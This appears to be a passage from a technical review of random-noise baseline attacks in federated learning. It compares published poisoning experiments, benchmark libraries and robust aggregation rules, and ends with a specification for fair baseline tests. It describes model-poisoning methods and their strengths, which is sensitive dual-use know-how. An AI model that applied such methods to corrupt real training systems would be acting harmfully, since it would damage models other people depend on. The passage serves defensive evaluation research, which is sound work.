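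The researchers say that overall performance was preserved, but the shared model's accuracy was about 82%, compared with about 91% for agents without an attack. They did not include a random baseline. It would have been a poor comparison for the targeted errors, but it could have shown whether the detector worked against simple attacks.

A fair test would run all three attacks under the same defenses. If a server discarded every RMP update, it would average only the five honest agents' updates, and any remaining loss of accuracy would come from the missing training of the other two agents. The test would also show whether AugMP's resemblance to honest updates lets it keep doing damage. Passing a distance check doesn't guarantee that it will, because the median and the trimmed mean don't use distances between whole updates.

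Cai's repository includes a Gaussian attack and a defense that assigns each agent a trust level. It reports results only for agents that train on wrong labels, where the defense raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 63.6%. Comparisons with Krum, the median and FLTrust are listed as planned work.

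## What the experiments show together about random baselines

All six experiments included a random attack, but they drew different numbers at different scales and tested them against different aggregation rules.

| Experiment | Numbers drawn | Scale | What the attacker must know | Malicious share | Outcome under averaging | Outcome under robust rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues, 2017 | Zero-mean Gaussian | Spread of 200 | Number of parameters | One third | Training never improves | Krum works about as well as without attackers |
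| Fang and colleagues, 2020 | Fitted Gaussian | Same as honest updates | Every honest update | 20% | Not tested | Error rate rises by about one point on average |
| Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2022 | Uniform random weights | Scaled up to replace the model | Number of devices and the server's learning rate | 3–20% | Guessing | Little damage if the rule discards enough updates |
| Cao and Gong, 2022 | Zero-mean Gaussian | Spread of one million | Number of parameters | 1% (averaging), 9% (trimmed mean) | Guessing | Accuracy falls by at most 4% |
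| Xie and colleagues, 2025 | Zero-mean noise | Very large and fixed | Number of parameters | 17% | Guessing | Error rate on MNIST changes by about one point or less |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025–26 | Fitted Gaussian | Possibly enlarged | Honest updates | 29% | Accuracy falls by 2.6 points | Not tested |

The scale of the noise and the aggregation rule account for most of the differences in outcome. In all four studies that tried wide noise under plain averaging, the model ended up doing no better than chance or never learned. Fitted noise, and wide noise under a rule that discards enough updates, usually lowered performance by a few percentage points at most. The share of malicious devices matters less. One device in 30 ruined a model by sending scaled-up random weights, while two in seven lowered a language model's performance by only 2.6 points by sending fitted noise.

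Random noise does sometimes damage models trained with robust rules. In one of the later tests by Fang and co-authors, wide noise tripled the error rate under the median. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) tested six robust rules on 60 devices with similar data, and four of them failed on Fashion-MNIST when only 10% of the devices sent random noise. The honest devices' gradients had exploded, or suddenly become enormous. A robust rule keeps its result close to the honest updates, which gives little protection when those updates are enormous too. Training became more stable when the researchers capped the gradients or added batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network within a steady range, so the failures were partly due to the model rather than the rules.

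Descriptions of the attack can also be misleading. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the Gaussian attack among early strategies that used "extreme values", but defines it as drawing values from a distribution estimated from honest updates, so the values are not extreme.

### Defaults in benchmark software

Benchmark software could standardize the random attack, because everyone who kept the default settings would run the same one. So far, the tools define it differently. *ByzFL* (2025) presents a Python library from EPFL. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes the security component of the FedML library, and FedML's *Attacks* page gives a sample configuration for it. Blades is both a benchmark suite and a study. Two smaller tools are FLTest, which seed-vt documents, and fedproc, which lists its attacks on its own *Attacks* page.

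| Tool | What a malicious device sends | Stated scale |
|---|---|---|
| ByzFL | A Gaussian draw for each parameter | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| FedSecurity | Random values in place of the model's weights | None in the sample configuration |
| Blades | Random noise as its update | None |
| FLTest | Its own update plus zero-mean Gaussian noise | A spread, sigma |
| fedproc | Zero-mean Gaussian noise | Matched to the length of the parameters |

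ByzFL has the clearest default, documented in full on its *Gaussian* page. But a fixed standard deviation doesn't give the attack a fixed strength, because the random vector gets longer as the number of parameters grows. With a standard deviation of 1, its length is about 100 in a model with 10,000 parameters, 1,000 in one with a million, and 8,200 in DistilBERT if the devices train all its parameters. The default also isn't scaled to the length of the honest updates.

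The Gaussian function returns one vector per call, while ByzFL's simulated attacker returns a list with one vector for each malicious device. Users should check whether that list contains separate draws or copies, because ten copies add about three times as much noise to the average as ten separate draws.

The FedML sample sets the attack mode to "random" and the number of attackers to one, with four devices per round. It has no setting for the distribution or its scale, so if a paper reported only these settings, readers could not judge the attack's strength.

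Blades is unclear about whether the attacker replaces its update with noise or adds noise to it. In the paper, the attacker uploads noise as its update, but Blades' *Overview* page describes the attack as "Put random noise to the updates", which could mean adding noise to a trained update. Three of the Blades researchers added noise to trained updates in a separate study.

Of the five, only Fedproc documents a noise scale tied to the system under attack. However, its sign-flip attack sends −W instead of W, which suggests that devices upload complete parameters. If so, the noise is as large as the parameters, so it can be many times larger than the change an honest device makes to them.

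### What a random baseline is good for

An advantage of zero-mean noise, which three of the six experiments used, is that the attacker needs little or no knowledge. Fitted noise and the scaled random weights of 2022 require more. A paper that fits the noise to every honest device can't describe its baseline as an attacker with no knowledge.

The attack also takes little computing, since the device only has to draw random numbers. By contrast, the most elaborate data poisoning that Fang and colleagues tried took days of computing and did little harm under robust aggregation rules.

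Reproducing a random attack in principle requires only its distribution, mean and spread, but researchers have often left out or confused one of these. The patent application for Krum gives 200 as both the standard deviation and the variance, and the large distances Cai and colleagues measured don't follow from their definition of random poisoning.

The best argument for the baseline is that it can separate the effect of an attack's design from the effect of having corrupt devices in the system. Cao and Gong's experiment does this well because their random attack and MPAF used the same information and scaling factor, and the trimmed mean discards extreme values however large they are. The difference between the random attack's loss of at most 4% and MPAF's loss of 32% therefore comes from the direction and coordination of the updates. The 2020 comparison separates the two effects less clearly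 because the crafted updates were both more extreme and better aimed than the fitted noise.

A random attack may combine several effects. Han and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten devices, one of them malicious, and compared four attacks under averaging. Random weights did the most damage, so the remaining experiments used them by default. But sending zero for every weight also lowered accuracy substantially. Zeros add no noise and only pull the parameters towards zero. Random weights centred on zero have the same pull on average, so much of their damage may come from this pull rather than from the noise.

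### Is it too easy to beat?

Comparing crafted attacks with a random baseline is worthwhile because an attack that fails to beat it has a serious problem. Several crafted attacks have failed to do more damage than random numbers, though critics can object that almost any deliberate attack should. Little is Enough was hardly more damaging than random noise in Xie and colleagues' tests, and the two were almost level in the language-model experiments. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) found that Little is Enough even raised accuracy on the Purchase dataset under Krum by 16 to 18 percentage points, which they attribute to the small added noise acting as regularisation (a restraint that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely).

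A large margin over random noise is much less informative, because stronger comparison attacks have been available since 2021. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr considered four kinds of attacker, based on whether they know the honest updates and whether they know the aggregation rule. In their attacks, the attacker takes an average of honest updates and shifts it as far as possible in a harmful direction without the server rejecting the result. One version is tailored to the server's rule, while Min-Max and Min-Sum are for attackers who don't know it.

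The table shows by how many percentage points each attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. A fifth of the devices were malicious, and the attacker didn't know the other devices' updates.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Crafted attack of 2020 | Little is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
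| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 11.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Suppose a new attack lowered this model's accuracy by 20 points under the trimmed mean. It would probably look impressive next to random noise, and it would do more damage than both older crafted attacks but less than half as much as the tailored one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr didn't include a random attack in this comparison, so their results don't show how much weaker than the crafted attacks it would be.

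The choice of baseline also affects how large an advance appears. Averaged over five datasets and eight defenses, PoisonedFL's error rate was 63 points higher than random noise's but 47 points higher than Min-Max's. The language-model papers report that GRMP did about four times as much damage as its two baselines, random noise and Little is Enough. Both baselines are among the weaker options, so a comparison with Min-Max might have produced a smaller ratio.

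No single crafted attack can replace the random one, however, because the ranking of crafted attacks depends on how the devices train. In the Blades experiments, reversing the direction of training had little effect when each device sent one gradient per round, even with 30% of the devices malicious. When each device took 20 training steps before sending its update, the same attack defeated four of the six rules on Fashion-MNIST with 15% malicious. Little is Enough and Min-Max, by contrast, did more damage when devices sent single gradients.

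### Does it flatter weak defenses?

A defense can pass the random test and still be weak. In 2018, the geometric median withstood Gaussian noise but not the coordinated attack. More recently, in FedSecurity, Han and colleagues ran Multi-Krum with ten devices and averaged the five updates with the best scores. By the condition they state, the number of malicious devices must be below (10 − 5)/2 − 1 = 1.5, which allows only one. Yet accuracy under the random attack stayed about the same with two or three malicious devices. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rule may have had some margin, but a test it passes so easily can't show the limits of its protection.

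Still, simple attacks can expose faults that sophisticated ones miss. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defense called divide-and-conquer (DnC), which finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those that lie farthest along it. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, DnC reduced the largest loss of accuracy from 36.8 points under earlier rules to 6.1, even against an attack designed to defeat it. But in the Blades experiments, DnC failed on Fashion-MNIST when just 5% of the devices reversed their training and every device took 20 steps per round.

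Random noise had a similar role when it caused gradients to explode under four of the six rules. A benchmark of only subtle attacks, which keep their updates close to the honest ones, might not have produced those failures. These results support keeping the random attack as a minimum test for a defense, alongside attacks designed to defeat that defense.

### How many devices an attacker could control

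A baseline's results also depend on the share of devices that are malicious, and most experiments use a far larger share than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. They argue that an attacker might corrupt the data on up to 0.1% of devices in a large public system, but could take over the software on only about 0.01%. Random attacks require control of the software unless the attacker can register fake devices. The earlier studies of untargeted attacks that they reviewed typically used 50 to 100 devices, all participating in every round, with 20–50% of them malicious.

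The estimate is based largely on cost. A phone that an attacker can modify costs about $25, so controlling 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million in hardware, and 1% would cost $250 million. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with such access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

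They found that even plain averaging lost only part of its accuracy at these shares. The table gives the percentages from their introduction.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. In one place, model poisoning lowers accuracy by 10 points and data poisoning by 2. Elsewhere, the drop is about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning.

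These results are relevant to random attacks because, under averaging, the model-poisoning attack was an enormous update in a harmful direction. Random noise of the same size would also wreck the model whenever the server included it. The model survived because the server selected only a few devices per round and so usually missed the malicious ones. That protection depends on how many devices the server selects. The next table shows how often at least one malicious device would take part if the server selected devices at random from a very large population.

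| Malicious share | 50 devices per round | 5,000 devices per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% of rounds | 39% of rounds |
| 0.1% | 5% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | Nearly all |
| 20% | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The experiments used 25 to 50 devices per round, although Shejwalkar and colleagues write that real systems may select up to 5,000. With 5,000 per round, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of devices could typically ruin an averaged model within the first few rounds. The experiments also measured damage by the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so a model that trained well for 200 rounds before an enormous update destroyed it would still score well. This measure is reasonable if the operator keeps earlier versions of the model and notices the collapse, but it doesn't show how bad the final model is.

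Their case for robust rules is stronger. With 0.1% of devices malicious, their strongest attacks had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean over 5,000 rounds, and lowered accuracy by less than 5% under a cap on update length. The later PoisonedFL attack builds up its effect over a similar number of rounds, but its published successes use at least 5% fake devices.

In more recent work, Khan and colleagues' simulation with about 342,000 users supports the view that large systems are hard to poison, while Chen and colleagues recommend in their 2026 framework testing with 1–10% of clients malicious. *EnCAgg* lets malicious clients decide independently in each round whether to attack, so their effective share changes over time. Its defense relies on the server knowing at least two honest clients.

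Small systems need separate treatment because even one malicious participant is a sizable share of the total. Han and colleagues note that collaborations between businesses often have fewer than ten participants, and one malicious participant among seven is 14%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such systems because the participants are companies bound by contracts.

Random and crafted attacks are hard to distinguish at realistic shares of malicious devices because both may change accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most attacks had effects this small under robust aggregation rules even when 1% of devices were malicious. An experiment therefore needs a larger share to reveal differences between attacks and a realistic share to show whether those differences would matter.

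### A worked specification

The earlier system of 100 devices can illustrate a fair random baseline. Ten of the devices are malicious, and the model has 10,000 parameters. Each honest update has a length of about 9.5, but their average is a step of length 1.

The zero-mean updates should have the same length as the honest ones. For honest updates with length 9.5 and 10,000 coordinates, this requires a standard deviation of 9.5/√10,000 = 0.095 per coordinate, less than a tenth of ByzFL's default. Honest updates change in length during training, so the experimenter should reset the standard deviation every round to match their median length. Fitted updates need no adjustment because an accurate fit already gives them the right length. If honest devices add noise for privacy, the experimenter should measure their updates with that noise included.

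Experiments should test both variants with random numbers redrawn every round and with random numbers that the attacker draws once and keeps. In the fitted variant, the attacker would keep each parameter's deviation from the honest mean, measured in standard deviations, while the mean and spread change. Little is Enough is closely related, since it shifts every parameter by the same number of standard deviations. Comparing it with a fixed random pattern of equal length would show whether its choice of direction matters.

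**Coordination.** Experiments should also test the fixed vectors in two forms, with a separate vector for each device and with one shared by all of them. The table shows how far the malicious devices would move the model under averaging if honest training did not correct any of that movement. The figures for the two variants are almost the same, but the fitted variant's figures leave out the honest mean, which its updates also contain.

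| Random numbers | Movement in one round | Movement after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New for each device and each round | 0.30 | 3 |
| One vector per device, repeated | 0.30 | 30 |
| One vector for all devices, repeated | 0.95 | 95 |

The controls should include one run with 100 honest devices and another with only the 90 that remain honest during the attack. The difference between them measures the effect of losing ten devices' training, which would otherwise count as damage from the attack. A run with very wide noise, such as the original spread of 200, tests whether the defense can handle a badly broken device. Where devices upload complete parameters, a run with all-zero weights would separately measure the pull towards zero.

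Experiments should test every attack against the same aggregation rules with the same settings, including how many updates each rule discards. A reasonable set is plain averaging, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, a cap on update length and FLTrust, because they limit malicious updates in different ways. The training method must also be the same, because it can change the results. In the Blades tests of Little is Enough with 20% of devices malicious, accuracy with median aggregation was 28% with ordinary training, 52% when devices used momentum (a running average of their gradients), and 14% when the server used it.

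Running every experiment with 10% of devices malicious and again with 1% would cover a share at which attacks usually differ and one closer to what an attacker might achieve. The 1% runs need more than 100 devices, because a single malicious device can't show the effects of coordination.

Each attack should be run several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting model, the division of the data and the attacker's random numbers. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two attacks' average accuracies has a standard error of about 1.6 points with three runs each, 0.9 with ten and 0.4 with fifty. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged three runs, and in one case Min-Max did 3.9 points more damage without access to the honest updates than with it, which they attribute to chance.

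The comparison should also include stronger attacks, namely simple reversal, Min-Max, PoisonedFL, and an attack tailored to each rule where one exists. Together these cover attackers with very different knowledge, and both single-round and long-term damage.

The experiment has 14 conditions: six forms of length-matched noise, wide noise, two runs without an attack, four stronger attacks and the new attack. Running each condition with every combination of five rules, two malicious shares and ten seeds takes 1,400 training runs, close to the roughly 1,500 in the Blades study.
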